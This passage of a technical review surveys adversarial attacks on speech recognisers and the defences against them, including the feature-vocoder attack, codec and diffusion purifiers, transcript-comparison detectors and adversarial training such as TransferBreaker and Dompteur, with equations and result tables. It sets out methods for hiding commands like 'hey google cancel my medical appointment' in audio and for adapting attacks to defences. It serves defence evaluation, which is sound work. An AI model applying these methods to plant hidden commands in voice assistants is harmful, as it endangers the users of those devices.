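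The number of attack steps also matters for the most encouraging result in *Precision-Varying Prediction*. Pizarro and colleagues combined their detector with an existing one that measures how uncertain the recogniser is. Against one version of this combination, an adaptive attack avoided detection only with a perturbation roughly as powerful as the speech, at a segmental SNR of −0.5 to 3.6 decibels. This would be a useful defence even though the attack still works, because people would hear the noise. But the adaptive attack ran for only 1,000 steps, compared with 4,000 for the ordinary ones, so a longer attack might have found quieter perturbations.

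Designing a good adaptive attack takes time and skill, and in 2020 Tramèr and colleagues thought that nobody could automate it. AI agents have since begun to do so. In *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025), the best combination of agents broke 37% of real defences and 87% of simplified ones written as exercises. *Claudini* (2026), a paper on attacks against language models, argues that attacks devised by AI agents should be the minimum test for any defence. Agents make it easier to look for weaknesses, but a better attacker may still break a defence that an agent could not.

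### The feature-vocoder study

An adaptive attack tests whether a defence works within its threat model. A defence can also fail because its threat model leaves out changes an attacker could easily make. Liao and colleagues showed this in June 2026 with the attack that also survived playback through a loudspeaker.

Most attacks add a perturbation to the waveform. Liao and colleagues instead pass the recording through WavLM, whose output describes speech sounds at a more abstract level than individual samples. They change these features and use a vocoder, a network that generates audio from such features, to produce a new recording:

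x′ = V(E(x) + δ), with ‖δ‖ ≤ 0.1 · ‖E(x)‖

E is the encoder, V is the vocoder, and the limit keeps the change to at most a tenth of the size of the features. The attacker computes a new perturbation for each recording, in 50 steps that take about ten seconds, whereas AudioShield, a similar method, uses one fixed perturbation for all speech. Each step lowers the probability that the public small version of Whisper assigns to the correct transcript. Two penalties keep the speech natural, one for abrupt changes in the features over time and one for added energy above 6,000 Hz.

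Liao and colleagues used this undefended model to make all their attack recordings, then tested the recordings on versions with defences. The table gives the word error rates on English audiobooks for the original and for a version with one form of adversarial training.

| Attack | Undefended Whisper-small | With adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.75% | 5.72% |
| Projected gradient descent | 61.06% | 8.69% |
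| Short sound that silences Whisper | 99.52% | 6.11% |
| VMI-FGSM, a waveform attack designed to transfer | 78.84% | 30.29% |
| Feature-vocoder attack | 75.43% | 71.26% |

The feature-vocoder attack adds more than 65 errors per hundred words, but a developer who tested only projected gradient descent would conclude that an attack adds about three. Three other forms of adversarial training did no better, with error rates between 67% and 71%. Four methods of processing the audio before recognition left error rates between 57% and 79%.

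People could still transcribe the altered recordings, with a word error rate of 5.47%. When the ten volunteers heard the clips without the originals, they judged 92% free of noticeable distortion. A larger study could give more precise figures, but the gap between 5% for people and 71% for the model is too wide to be explained by the small number of listeners.

Adversarial training had prepared the model for small changes to individual samples of the waveform. Regenerating the speech or changing its prosody can alter those samples far more than a limit meant to keep perturbations quiet would allow, even if the speech sounds much the same.

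The study is therefore not an example of a missing adaptive attack. Liao and colleagues chose the settings for every attack using only the undefended model and automatic measures of speech quality. The feature-vocoder attack succeeded without being adapted to the defence because it makes a kind of change that the defence was not built to handle. Carlini and colleagues would not call this a break, since the defence's claims did not cover such changes. They would still call it useful research, because it shows that the claimed protection may be of little use in practice.

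The two failings need different tests. To find out whether adversarial training protects against changes within the limit on each sample, an evaluator has to stay within that limit and compute gradients through the defended model. Liao and colleagues didn't do this, so the 8.69% measures only how well examples from the undefended model transfer. A white-box attack would probably raise it considerably. To find out whether the protection is broad enough, the evaluator has to try other kinds of change. An attacker could also combine the two by optimising the features against the defended model, which might push the error rate above 71%.

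Comparing 8.69% with 71.26% also overstates the effect of changing the features. VMI-FGSM, which still adds a perturbation to the waveform, reached 30.29%, so a better perturbation attack accounts for about a third of the gap. The remaining 41 percentage points are the stronger evidence that the threat model was too narrow.

### The minimum report

Most items in the table below come from the checklist by Carlini and colleagues, who warn against following it mechanically. The table adds delay, which matters especially for live speech.

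| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Threat model | The attacker's goal and knowledge, the permitted changes, and why these limits are realistic |
| Adaptive attack | The loss, settings and number of steps for an attack on the whole defence, with results for each recording and after repeated tries |
| Attacks outside the assumed bound | Results for other changes, such as resynthesised speech, altered prosody or echo, that the developers did not train on |
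| Clean accuracy | WER on unaltered recordings with and without the defence, for every model and language |
| Delay | The time added to each recording, and the hardware |
| False alarms | The share of clean recordings rejected and the share of attacks caught, at the same threshold |

Developers should report clean accuracy separately for each model because an average can hide a problem in one of them. Pizarro and colleagues propose switching precision at random as a defence and describe the loss of accuracy as minimal, which is true for most of their English models. For one model, however, the word error rate rose from 2.92% at its usual precision to 3.84% with random switching, nearly a third more errors. In the study by Liao and colleagues, adversarial training raised Whisper's error rate on clean speech from 4.75% to 5.72%. That is about one extra error per hundred words for every user,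 whether or not anyone attacks.

A defence that otherwise works well can be too slow to use. Pizarro and colleagues measured 0.08 seconds per recording for their detector and 7.36 seconds for an earlier one that keeps adding noise until the transcript changes. Few people would wait seven seconds for a voice command to turn on a light. Both detectors ran on a data-centre graphics card, so the delay on a phone or a smart speaker could be much longer.

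The detection score that Pizarro and colleagues use summarises performance across every possible threshold, but a product has to use a single threshold, so the score is not enough to assess false alarms. The right threshold depends on how rare attacks are. Suppose one recording in 10,000 is an attack, and a detector catches 95% of attacks and rejects 1% of clean recordings. Out of a million recordings, it would catch 95 of the 100 attacks and reject about 10,000 clean recordings, so more than 99% of its alarms would be false.

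## Can harmful perturbations be removed or detected before recognition?

A developer who uses someone else's recogniser usually can't retrain it, but can process or check a recording before acting on the transcript. The developer can try to remove the perturbation while keeping the words, or look for signs of an attack so that the device can refuse the recording or ask the user to confirm it. Both kinds of defence have often looked excellent until attackers took them into account.

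### Filtering, resampling and compression

An optimised perturbation depends on exact sample values, so a small change to the samples may break the attack. The words may remain intact, since people can understand speech even over a bad phone line. *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2018) tried three such changes. Quantisation rounds every sample to a multiple of 256. Downsampling halves the sampling rate to 8,000 samples per second and then estimates the missing samples. Median smoothing replaces each sample with the median of its neighbours.

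Downsampling, quantisation and smoothing all stopped attackers who didn't expect them. In a test on songs from CommanderSong, an attack that hides commands in music, Kaldi recognised every command before processing but at most 8% afterwards. Recovering the original words was harder, and about three quarters of the transcription errors remained on Common Voice recordings altered with Carlini and Wagner's attack. The defences also increased errors on clean audiobooks. Downsampling nearly quadrupled the error rate, while quantisation and smoothing raised it by 13% and 18%.

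Yang and colleagues then optimised the attack for each transformation, and it succeeded 90% to 100% of the time, but the perturbations had to be louder. On audiobooks, their average peak rose from 36 decibels below the speech's peak to 24 below for smoothing, 21 for downsampling and 11 for quantisation. The researchers write that people can ignore the increase for quantisation, but a perturbation 11 decibels below the speech's peak has more than a quarter of its amplitude.

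Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition*, tested 22 transformations and found most of them ineffective against adaptive attacks. Some compression formats resisted attacks that used the usual differentiable stand-in, which computes gradients as if the defence did nothing. Compression may remove the perturbations, or the stand-in may give the attacker poor gradients.

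### Neural audio codecs

Newer experiments on neural audio codecs help to separate these explanations. A neural codec uses one network to turn sound into vectors and another to turn the vectors back into sound. In between, it replaces each vector with entries from fixed lists called codebooks. The first codebook supplies the nearest entry, the second supplies the entry nearest to what is left over, and so on:

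q_k = the entry in codebook k nearest to r_k, and r_(k+1) = r_k − q_k

Here r_1 is the original vector, and the codec rebuilds the sound from the sum of the chosen entries. Suppose the vector is a single number, 7.3, the first codebook contains 0, 5 and 10, and the second contains −2, 0 and 2. The codec picks 5, which leaves 2.3, and then picks 2, so the output is 7. If a perturbation raises the number to 7.4, the output is still 7. If it raises the number to 7.6, the codec picks 10 and then −2, so the output is 8. The codec therefore removes most tiny changes but magnifies those that alter which entries it picks.

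Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026) tested three neural audio codecs with small versions of Whisper and wav2vec 2.0 in *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*. An attack designed without considering the codec gave Whisper a word error rate of 38.5%. The neural codecs reduced this to between 9% and 11%, while the older formats MP3 and Opus reduced it only to 19% to 20%. For wav2vec 2.0, MP3 and Opus did more harm than the attack, raising the error rate from 10% to about 17%. A medium number of codebooks often worked best, because too few damaged the speech and too many preserved the perturbation.

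Prescott and colleagues next ran an adaptive attack with the usual stand-in and allowed a perturbation five times as large. Whisper's error rate with the codecs was about 7%, lower than under the weaker attack that ignored them. This suggests that the attack failed rather than that the defence was strong, and they confirmed that the optimisation had made little progress.

Their stronger attack replaces the choice of the nearest entry with a weighted average of all of them. The weight of entry e_j is

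w_j = exp(−‖r − e_j‖² / τ) / Σ_i exp(−‖r − e_i‖² / τ)

With a large τ, many entries contribute, so the attacker gets a gradient for moving towards a different entry. The attack gradually lowers τ until the average is close to a hard choice, and the final test uses the real codec. This attack caused many more errors with small and medium numbers of codebooks, and the apparent advantage of a medium number mostly disappeared. Prescott and colleagues used the same τ schedule for every codec, so a better attack probably exists.

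Poor gradients may therefore also explain why some compression formats withstood attacks in the experiments by Chen, Zhao and colleagues. A developer who chose the number of codebooks that did best in the first test would have prepared for an attacker who doesn't know about the codec.

### Adding noise and rebuilding the speech

A more ambitious way to remove a perturbation is to regenerate the speech. An early attempt by Yang and colleagues used an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs its input. The autoencoder more than doubled the word error rate on clean speech and didn't restore the original words in attacked recordings.

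Diffusion models, which learn to turn noise into realistic sound in many small steps, are much better at generating speech. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model*, introduced AudioPure, which uses only the last few of these steps:

1. Scale the recording x down slightly and add random noise z, giving x_n = √ᾱ_n · x + √(1 − ᾱ_n) · z. A larger n means a smaller ᾱ_n and more noise.
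2. Use the diffusion model to estimate the noise in x_n.
3. Subtract part of that estimate and add a little fresh noise, giving x_(n−1).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until n is zero, and pass the result to the recogniser.

If β_n is the amount of noise that belongs to step n, α_n is 1 − β_n and ᾱ_n is the product of the α values up to n. Step 3 is then

x_(n−1) = (1/√α_n) · (x_n − β_n/√(1 − ᾱ_n) · e(x_n, n)) + σ_n · z′

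where e is the estimated noise, z′ the fresh noise and σ_n its size. The added noise is meant to drown the perturbation, and the model, which has learned what clean speech sounds like, then removes both.

The right amount of noise depends on the size of the perturbation. When the perturbation was limited to about 66 on the 16-bit scale, the recogniser was 94% accurate after one step of noise but only 67% accurate after ten, because ten steps also erased speech. When the limit was eight times as large, accuracy was 0% after one step and 69% after five. The defender doesn't know the perturbation's size in advance. Wu and colleagues chose three steps, which lowered accuracy on clean recordings from 100% to 97%.

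The evidence for AudioPure is unusually strong for an audio defence. The attacker in its tests could compute gradients through the whole diffusion process rather than through a substitute for it. After 100 attack steps, accuracy was 84%, compared with 71% for adversarial training and 1% for simple filters and smoothing. Accuracy stopped falling after about 70 steps, and averaging gradients over several draws of noise made little difference.

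The task was easy, however, because each recording contained a single spoken digit, so the result is weak evidence about full transcripts. If a recogniser got each word right 84% of the time, independently of the others, it would transcribe only about one ten-word sentence in six without a mistake. A recogniser can sometimes use surrounding words to correct errors, but an attacker also benefits when one wrong word leads to another.

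Bai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification*, asked which part of AudioPure protects the system. They measured the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where a system rejects genuine speakers as often as it accepts impostors. An attack raised the rate from 1.25% to 69.35%. One step of AudioPure lowered it to 3.85%, and adding the noise without removing it lowered the rate to 4.05% in about a tenth of the time. Scaling the recording without adding noise had no effect.

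They concluded that most of the protection comes from the noise, and trained a network to choose better noise for each recording. Their purifier, PnP-Diff, mixes the network's output u(x) with random noise z:

noise(x) = 0.7 · u(x) + √(1 − 0.7²) · z

During training, they purified both clean and attacked recordings and rewarded the network when the speaker verifier gave both results a high similarity score against the clean original. The table gives equal error rates for a 50-step attack. The last column gives the time needed to process one second of audio, including speaker verification.

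| Purifier | Genuine speech | Ordinary attack | Adaptive attack | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.25% | 69.35% | – | – |
| Fixed random noise | 2.95% | 3.80% | 41.60% | 0.006 s |
| AudioPure, one step | 2.90% | 3.85% | 10.40% | 0.050 s |
| PnP-Diff, one step | 1.75% | 4.45% | 11.15% | 0.014 s |
| PnP-Diff, two steps | 2.40% | 4.10% | 9.35% | 0.014 s |

The adaptive results undermine the conclusion about noise. Fixed noise was as good as AudioPure against the ordinary attack but four times worse against the adaptive one. Both defenses leave speech about equally noisy, so the difference probably comes from AudioPure's denoising network. Either that network removes something that plain noise doesn't, or it makes the attacker's gradients less useful. We can't tell which from their experiment, because Bai and colleagues describe only one 50-step attack and don't report testing whether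 more steps or averaged gradients would make it stronger.

PnP-Diff is still the better compromise for a bank that wants to reject few genuine customers. It also did not harm transcription, since Whisper's error rate on clean audiobooks was 3.1% with it and 3.9% without. But it made the speech sound much worse, which matters if a person will listen to the recording later. An automatic quality score fell from 4.2 to 2.3 out of 5.

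Purifiers like these rely on the perturbation being unlike speech. The feature-vocoder attack, which makes its changes with a speech generator, largely survived the audio processing that Liao and colleagues tried.

### Comparing transcripts

A detector only has to flag an unstable transcript, not restore the original words. Yang and colleagues built the speech detector that Tramèr and colleagues broke. It compares the transcript of a recording's first half with the transcript of the whole. This relies on temporal dependency, the way each part of a recording relates to what comes before and after. In one example, before the attack, the full recording gave "then good bye said the rats and they went home" and the first half gave "then good bye said the raps". After the attack, the full recording gave "hey google" and the first half gave "he is".

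The detector needs no training and scored 0.93 to 0.94 against ordinary attacks, where guessing would score 0.5. But a cut can split a word, as it did with "rats", so some clean recordings look suspicious. Yang and colleagues also left out one-second commands because their temporal dependency is not obvious, although many instructions to voice assistants are about that length.

They tried three adaptive attacks. Altering only the first half worked 2% of the time. Attacking the halves separately failed because joining them changed the transcript. Attacking the whole recording and its first half together reduced the score to 0.61, but cutting at a random point raised it again. The score was still 0.79 when the attacker prepared for cuts at a half, two thirds and three quarters of the way through. The random cut could fall anywhere from 20% to 80% of the way through, so the attack may have failed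 on early cuts.

*Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"* (2019) describes this method as the only one designed specifically to detect adversarial audio, and as highly effective against traditional attacks. Tramèr and colleagues broke it a few months later with an attack that also covered the case where the audio is cut a quarter of the way through.

Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2021), in *WaveGuard*, compare the transcript of the whole recording with the transcript of a processed copy. If g is the processing, f the recogniser and d the share of characters that differ, the detector raises an alarm when

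d(f(x), f(g(x))) > threshold

Besides quantisation, downsampling and filtering, they tried two methods that keep mainly what matters for understanding speech. One reduces the recording to a mel spectrogram with 80 channels, throws away the exact timing of the waves, and estimates a new waveform. The other, linear predictive coding, describes each sample by the 20 before it:

x(n) = a_1 · x(n−1) + … + a_20 · x(n−20) + s(n)

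The coefficients a_1 to a_20 describe the shape of the speaker's vocal tract, and s is the sound from the vocal cords. The defence keeps the coefficients and replaces s with random noise, which makes the speech sound more like a whisper. An attacker then has to change the coefficients, which also changes the speech sounds that people hear.

All five methods detected at least 95% of ordinary targeted attacks. They were less accurate against universal perturbations (83% to 92%) because these distort the transcript without forcing a very different phrase. On an ordinary processor, the mel method took 0.57 seconds per recording and linear predictive coding took 0.78 seconds, compared with 2.5 seconds for DeepSpeech. The second transcription can run alongside the first if the hardware allows.

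The adaptive attack tried to make the original and the processed copy both produce the target t:

minimise over δ: c · ‖δ‖² + ℓ(f(x + δ), t) + ℓ(f(g(x + δ)), t)

The table gives the perturbation's peak relative to the speech. Without a defence, the attack needed a peak of only −45 decibels. A score below 0.5 means that attacks looked less suspicious than ordinary speech.

| Processing | Peak of perturbation | Detection score |
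|---|---|---|
| Filtering | −44 dB | 0.45 |
| Quantisation | −37 dB | 0.11 |
| Downsampling | −33 dB | 0.31 |
| Mel spectrogram | −29 dB | 0.97 |
| Mel spectrogram | −15 dB | 0.48 |
| Linear predictive coding | −29 dB | 0.94 |
| Linear predictive coding | −17 dB | 0.21 |

Quantisation is a weaker defence than Yang and colleagues' results suggested. On Common Voice, their attack needed a perturbation peaking at −9 decibels, while Hussain and colleagues needed only −37, even though they rounded four times as coarsely. Yang and colleagues designed the perturbation in multiples of 256, but an attacker who uses a differentiable stand-in for the rounding step can push a sample just past the point where it rounds differently.

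The mel method forced the attacker to use a perturbation about 30 times as large as without a defence, which people would hear. But the method may be less robust than this result suggests. At −29 decibels, the attack produced the exact target from only 34% of the unprocessed recordings, although that target normally needs a far quieter perturbation. Hussain and colleagues gave the attack's two loss terms equal weight, though the terms probably conflicted, and adjusting the weights during the attack might allow a quieter perturbation. They also tested only targeted adaptive attacks, and an attacker who only wants to ruin the transcript doesn't have to make two versions of a recording agree on a particular sentence.

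### Several recognisers and simulated rooms

A detector can also compare transcripts of the recording from different recognisers. These should mostly agree on clean speech, but a targeted attack rarely transfers between unrelated models, so disagreement suggests an attack. The defence requires at least one extra transcription, and if the other recognisers are commercial services, the developer has to pay for them and send them the user's speech.

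A 2024 detector combines this idea with simulated rooms. It makes at least three copies of the recording, each with the echo of a randomly chosen room, and inserts short bursts of noise into the silent gaps. Google's and Amazon's services and a second version of DeepSpeech transcribe the copies. The detector flags the recording if their transcripts differ too much on average from the main recogniser's. Its designers set the threshold to reject fewer than 5% of clean recordings.

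The defence's designers calculated accuracy by subtracting the rates of false alarms and missed attacks from 100%. It was 98.2% against an attack optimised over 16 rooms, and 98.5% against one meant to fool several recognisers. But the second attack couldn't use gradients from Google's or Amazon's models, and neither attack covered the whole defence. The designers tried to combine the two attacks, but this took too much computation and made the perturbation more prominent than the speech. That is encouraging, but another attacker might have more computing power or a more efficient method.

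Comparing transcripts from two models descended from Whisper would be a weak check, because both could make similar mistakes under attack. Unrelated recognisers are safer, but they disagree more often on accented speech, names and noisy recordings, which causes false alarms.

### Do attacks built for rooms survive these defences?

An attack that works through a loudspeaker has to tolerate echoes, noise and lost frequencies, so it should also withstand some filtering, though not necessarily a codec or quantisation. Hussain and colleagues tested this by applying five detection methods to the attacks that Qin and colleagues had optimised for simulated rooms. Four methods detected every attack, and the fifth, quantisation, detected 95%.

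Removing these attacks was much harder than detecting them. In one example, a speaker said "he did find it soon after dawn and not far from the sand pits", and the attack changed the transcript to "hey google cancel my medical appointment". After quantisation, the transcript was still "hey de laggle cancel my medical appointment". The two transcripts of the attacked audio differ enough to raise an alarm, but an assistant that only cleaned the audio might still cancel the appointment.

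CommanderSong, which can also work through the air, was less robust. Simple processing removed most of its commands, and the temporal-dependency detector caught all of its songs. The paper on the 2024 detector found the opposite with its own attack, which was optimised to work in rooms and reduced the accuracy of simple defences such as added noise to 0%. The difference may lie in how each attack was optimised, so whether an attack works in a room doesn't reliably predict whether it will survive a defence.

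These tests used digital files. Sadasivan and colleagues came closer to real conditions by recording their noise through the air before applying a neural codec, which stopped it. However, they hadn't adapted the noise to the codec. In a full test, researchers would optimise an attack for the room and the defence together, play it through a loudspeaker, and apply the defence to the recording.

### When most alarms are false

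Bai and colleagues also used PnP-Diff as a detector, by measuring how much purification changed the speaker verifier's score. It caught 96.6% of ordinary attacks with a false-alarm rate of 1%. With one attack in 10,000 calls, a bank that checked 200,000 calls a week would catch about 19 of 20 attacks and flag about 2,000 genuine callers. If p is the share of calls that are attacks, D the detection rate and F the false-alarm rate, the chance that an alarm is real is

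D · p / (D · p + F · (1 − p))

Half of the alarms are real when F · (1 − p) equals D · p. To reach that point at the same detection rate, the bank would need to cut its false-alarm rate a hundredfold, to about 0.01%. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but also miss more attacks.

A developer would need to test about 30,000 clean recordings with no false alarms to be 95% confident that a detector's false alarm rate is below 0.01%. Hussain and colleagues report very high detection of some targeted attacks with no false alarms, but they used only 100 clean recordings, so the true false alarm rate could be as high as 3%.

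How much a false alarm matters depends on how the voice assistant responds to it. At a false alarm rate of 1%, a household that gives 20 commands a day would get one about every five days. That may be acceptable if the assistant only asks for confirmation, but not if it refuses to call for help. Asking the user to repeat the command is weak confirmation because an attacker can play the recording again. For a risky action such as unlocking a door, confirming with a button on the user's phone is safer because an attacker can't press it by playing a recording.

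## Can the recognition model itself be made robust?

Purifiers and detectors leave the recogniser unchanged, but a developer who can retrain it can try to make perturbations harmless, or at least force attackers to use louder ones.

### Training on attacks

Adversarial training combines two optimisation problems. If θ stands for the model's parameters, the developer solves

minimise over θ: E[max over δ of ℓ(f_θ(x + δ), y)], with |δ_i| ≤ ε for every sample i

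The inner problem is an untargeted attack, and the outer problem is ordinary training on the recordings it alters. In practice, the developer alters each batch of recordings with a few steps of projected gradient descent against the current model, then updates the parameters to lower the loss on the altered recordings, usually together with the clean ones.

For small perturbations, the inner maximum is about ℓ(f_θ(x), y) + ε · Σ |g_i|, where g_i is the gradient of the loss with respect to sample i. Training therefore reduces both the ordinary loss and the size of the gradients, which makes the model less sensitive to changes anywhere in the recording.

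The attack steps slow training. Nafez and colleagues fine-tuned the medium-sized Whisper model on 30 hours of Polish speech with one consumer graphics card. A pass through the data took 0.42 hours with ordinary fine-tuning and 2.91 hours with ten attack steps per recording. At those speeds, one pass through Whisper's original 680,000 hours of training data would take 1.1 years without attacks and 7.5 years with them.

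Long transcripts add to the difficulty because the model has to resist perturbations at every position in a sentence. Whisper chooses from more than 50,000 tokens at each position, whereas an image classifier chooses only one label. Strong attacks on sentences also need many steps, which is why Olivier and Raj (2021), in *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, consider adversarial training even harder for speech than for classification. Carlini and Wagner's attack took about an hour per recording in 2018. At that rate, one pass over thirty hours of speech, cut into 10,800 ten-second clips, would have taken about 15 months. Developers train against much weaker attacks instead, which may leave the model vulnerable to stronger ones.

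### Does adversarial training suit speech?

Abdullah and colleagues argued against adversarial training in 2020 because it would make recognisers less accurate for ordinary users and wouldn't stop attacks on the signal processing. Nafez and colleagues confirmed the loss of accuracy. Across four models and three languages, standard adversarial training raised the average word error rate on clean speech from 16.4% to 20.3%, or nearly a quarter more errors. It also cut the error rate under attack from 92.6% to 42.8%, a large benefit, but a transcript with that many errors is still of little use.

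Users might not notice the loss of accuracy, because in all 12 combinations of model and language, the adversarially trained model made fewer errors on clean speech than the public model had made before any fine-tuning. A company that adapts a public model to Polish while training it on attacks still gives its customers a better recogniser than the original.

The argument about signal processing still holds, since Nafez and colleagues tested only small perturbations added to the waveform. They did not test attacks on the signal processing, or attacks that make other kinds of change, such as the feature-vocoder attack of Liao and colleagues.

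### A weakness inherited from public models

Nafez and colleagues designed TransferBreaker, a form of adversarial training, for companies that fine-tune a public model and keep the result secret. They fine-tuned two versions of Whisper and two CTC models, wav2vec 2.0 and MMS, on about 30 hours of speech each in Polish, Portuguese and Arabic. They then computed perturbations on the public versions, without querying the fine-tuned models, and tested the perturbations on those models.

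The attack raised the average word error rate from 16.4% to 92.6%. The least affected model, a large Whisper model fine-tuned on Polish, had a word error rate of 68.4%. Abdullah and colleagues had suspected in 2020 that attacks might transfer in this way. They had found that hidden commands made for Kaldi also worked on a commercial service, which they thought might use a fine-tuned version of Kaldi.

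Fine-tuning on more data hardly improved robustness. Nafez and colleagues fine-tuned Whisper and wav2vec 2.0 on up to 1,000 hours of Polish parliamentary speech. The error rate on clean speech kept falling, but between 30 and 1,000 hours the error rate under attack fell by only four or five percentage points, to about 82%. A company therefore can't rely on fine-tuning with its own data to remove the weakness.

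### How TransferBreaker works

The first component, base adversarial fine-tuning, computes the training perturbations on the public model, which stays fixed, instead of on the model in training. If f_b is the public model and f_t the one that the company is fine-tuning, the developer solves

minimise over θ: E[ℓ(f_t(x + δ_b), y)], where δ_b maximises ℓ(f_b(x + δ), y)

Base adversarial fine-tuning is an easier problem than standard adversarial training. Suppose a recording has only two samples, each of which an attack can change by up to ε, and the fine-tuned model's gradients for them are 3 and −2. Standard adversarial training penalises the worst case, which is 3ε + 2ε = 5ε. If the attack on the public model raises both samples by ε, it increases the fine-tuned model's loss by 3ε − 2ε = ε, and base adversarial fine-tuning penalises only this increase. The fine-tuned model can therefore stay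 sensitive to changes that an attack on the public model wouldn't make.

The second component keeps the encoder's output stable. Let h_t(x + δ) be the fine-tuned encoder's output for the altered recording, h_b(x) the public encoder's output for the clean one, and d the number of values in each. The developer adds the penalty

(1/d) · ‖h_t(x + δ) − h_b(x)‖²

Nafez and colleagues call this latent Jacobian regularisation, because it limits how much a small perturbation δ changes the encoder's output. They use the public encoder as the reference because it doesn't change. If training could change both outputs, it could minimise the penalty by making the encoder produce the same output for every recording.

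The third component, HybridGrad, prepares the model for attackers who know about the defence. It computes perturbations from both models' gradients. At step k of n, the attack follows the direction

(1 − w) · g_b/‖g_b‖ + w · g_t/‖g_t‖, with w = 0.5 · k/n

Here g_b and g_t are the gradients of the public and the fine-tuned model, and dividing each by its size stops either from dominating. Over ten steps, the fine-tuned model's share grows from 5% to 50%. The resulting perturbation tends to fool both models, which it must do to transfer from one to the other.

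For each batch, a random choice with equal odds decides whether the perturbation comes from the public model alone or from both. The total loss is

ℓ(f_t(x), y) + 4 · ℓ(f_t(x + δ), y) + 2.5 · (1/d) · ‖h_t(x + δ) − h_b(x)‖²

The training perturbations are also louder than the test perturbations, at 22 dB SNR instead of 27 dB, to make up for the small number of steps.

The table gives word error rates for the medium-sized Whisper model on Polish speech. The last column gives the results when the attacker has trained a surrogate with the same defence.

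| Training | Clean speech | Attack from public model | Attack from surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base adversarial fine-tuning | 11.0% | 22.4% | 57.6% |
| With encoder penalty | 10.8% | 19.5% | 56.6% |
| With HybridGrad | 12.8% | 28.4% | 45.8% |
| With both (TransferBreaker) | 12.0% | 24.2% | 44.1% |

The first two components alone give the best protection against an attacker who uses the public model. Adding HybridGrad lowers that protection by about five percentage points but raises protection against the better-informed attacker by more than 12.

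Averaged over all models and languages, TransferBreaker had a word error rate of 27.8% under attacks generated with the public model and 18.9% on clean speech. Both rates were lower than with standard adversarial training. One pass through the training data took 5.2 hours, about 12 times as long as ordinary fine-tuning, but the finished model runs at the usual speed.

TransferBreaker also improved accuracy on audio compressed with a mobile phone codec. The Polish Whisper model had an error rate of 15.6% with TransferBreaker and 17.8% with ordinary fine-tuning. The error rates of the two CTC models fell by three and four percentage points. A service that transcribes phone calls might therefore gain accuracy from adversarial training.

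Retraining worked much better than purifying the audio before recognition. With a purifier based on diffusion, as in AudioPure, the Polish Whisper model still had an error rate of 51.8% under attack, and its error rate on clean speech rose from 9.6% to 23.1%.

### An attacker who copies the defence

An attacker who knows how TransferBreaker works can apply it to the same public model and use the result as a surrogate. Nafez and colleagues tested surrogates trained on audiobook recordings and on the company's own recordings, as well as an attack with full access to the company's model. The table shows TransferBreaker's average error rates for Whisper and wav2vec 2.0 in Polish and Portuguese.

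| What the attacker uses | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| No attack | 17% |
| Public model | 26% |
| Surrogate trained on other recordings | 45% |
| Surrogate trained on the company's recordings | 49% |
| The company's model | 58% |

TransferBreaker's advantage over standard adversarial training is 15 percentage points against attacks from the public model, but less than two against attacks from surrogates trained on other recordings (43.1% and 45.0%, averaged over six combinations of model and language). It has no advantage when the attacker has full access. Nafez and colleagues did not repeat the training, so the smaller difference could be chance.

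Building the surrogate takes little compute. TransferBreaker's four passes through 30 hours of speech take about 21 hours on a consumer graphics card, and the code is public. If evaluators assume that the attacker knows the defence, 43.1% is a fairer summary of the defence's strength than 27.8%. The attack behind the 43.1% figure seems reasonably strong, because a much more compute-intensive attack using six versions of the surrogate raised error rates in Polish by only about two percentage points.

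Nafez and colleagues tested TransferBreaker only against untargeted attacks on digital files. It may do better against targeted attacks, because a model that gets 43% of words wrong has not necessarily output the attacker's sentence.

### Forcing the attack to be audible

In *Dompteur* (2021), Eisenhofer and colleagues have a more modest aim. They accept that attacks will succeed and try to ensure that people can hear them. They delete the inaudible sound in which attackers hide perturbations and train the recogniser on what remains.

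Their filter calculates the masking threshold for every moment and frequency, as an attacker would, and keeps a component of the sound only if

level > masking threshold + m

The margin m is in decibels. At m = 0, the filter removes only what the model of hearing classifies as inaudible, and a larger margin also removes faint audible sound. In the earlier example of a 96-decibel tone at 1,000 Hz, the threshold at 1,200 Hz was about 80 decibels, so an attacker could hide an 80-decibel tone there. With a margin of 12 decibels, a tone at 1,200 Hz must exceed about 92 decibels to reach the recogniser, nearly as loud as the 1,000 Hz tone. A second filter removes everything below 200 Hz and above 7,000 Hz.

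Eisenhofer and colleagues retrained Kaldi from scratch on 81 hours of filtered speech. The frequency limits alone lowered its word error rate from 5.90% to 5.55%. Adding the masking filter raised it to 6.10% at a margin of zero and 7.83% at 14 decibels. The recogniser retrained at a margin of zero handled unfiltered speech well, with an error rate of 6.33%, which suggests that it had learned not to rely on inaudible sound.

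In the adaptive test, the attacker had full access to the model and no limit on the perturbation. The attacker had to make the model transcribe 50 recordings, each about five seconds long, as "send secret financial report". The attacker tried four step sizes and kept the quietest successful perturbation for each recording. A negative segmental SNR means the perturbation is more powerful than the speech.

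| System | Successful attacks | Average segmental SNR |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Kaldi, masked attack | 37 of 50 | 8.7 dB |
| Ordinary Kaldi, unmasked attack | 50 of 50 | 5.8 dB |
| Dompteur, m = 0 | 50 of 50 | 3.4 dB |
| Dompteur, m = 6 | 46 of 50 | −4.7 dB |
| Dompteur, m = 9 | 27 of 50 | −7.1 dB |
| Dompteur, m = 12 | 2 of 50 | −15.6 dB |
| Dompteur, m = 14 | 0 of 50 | – |

The 355 people in the listening test easily distinguished these attacks from clean recordings and from attacks on ordinary Kaldi, even though Eisenhofer and colleagues had chosen the recordings with the quietest successful attacks on the 12-decibel version. The trend in the table is also convincing up to a margin of 9 decibels. Their headline result, that Dompteur forces attackers to add 24.33 decibels of noise on average, is weaker because it is the difference between the first row and the row for 12 decibels, where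 only two attacks succeeded.

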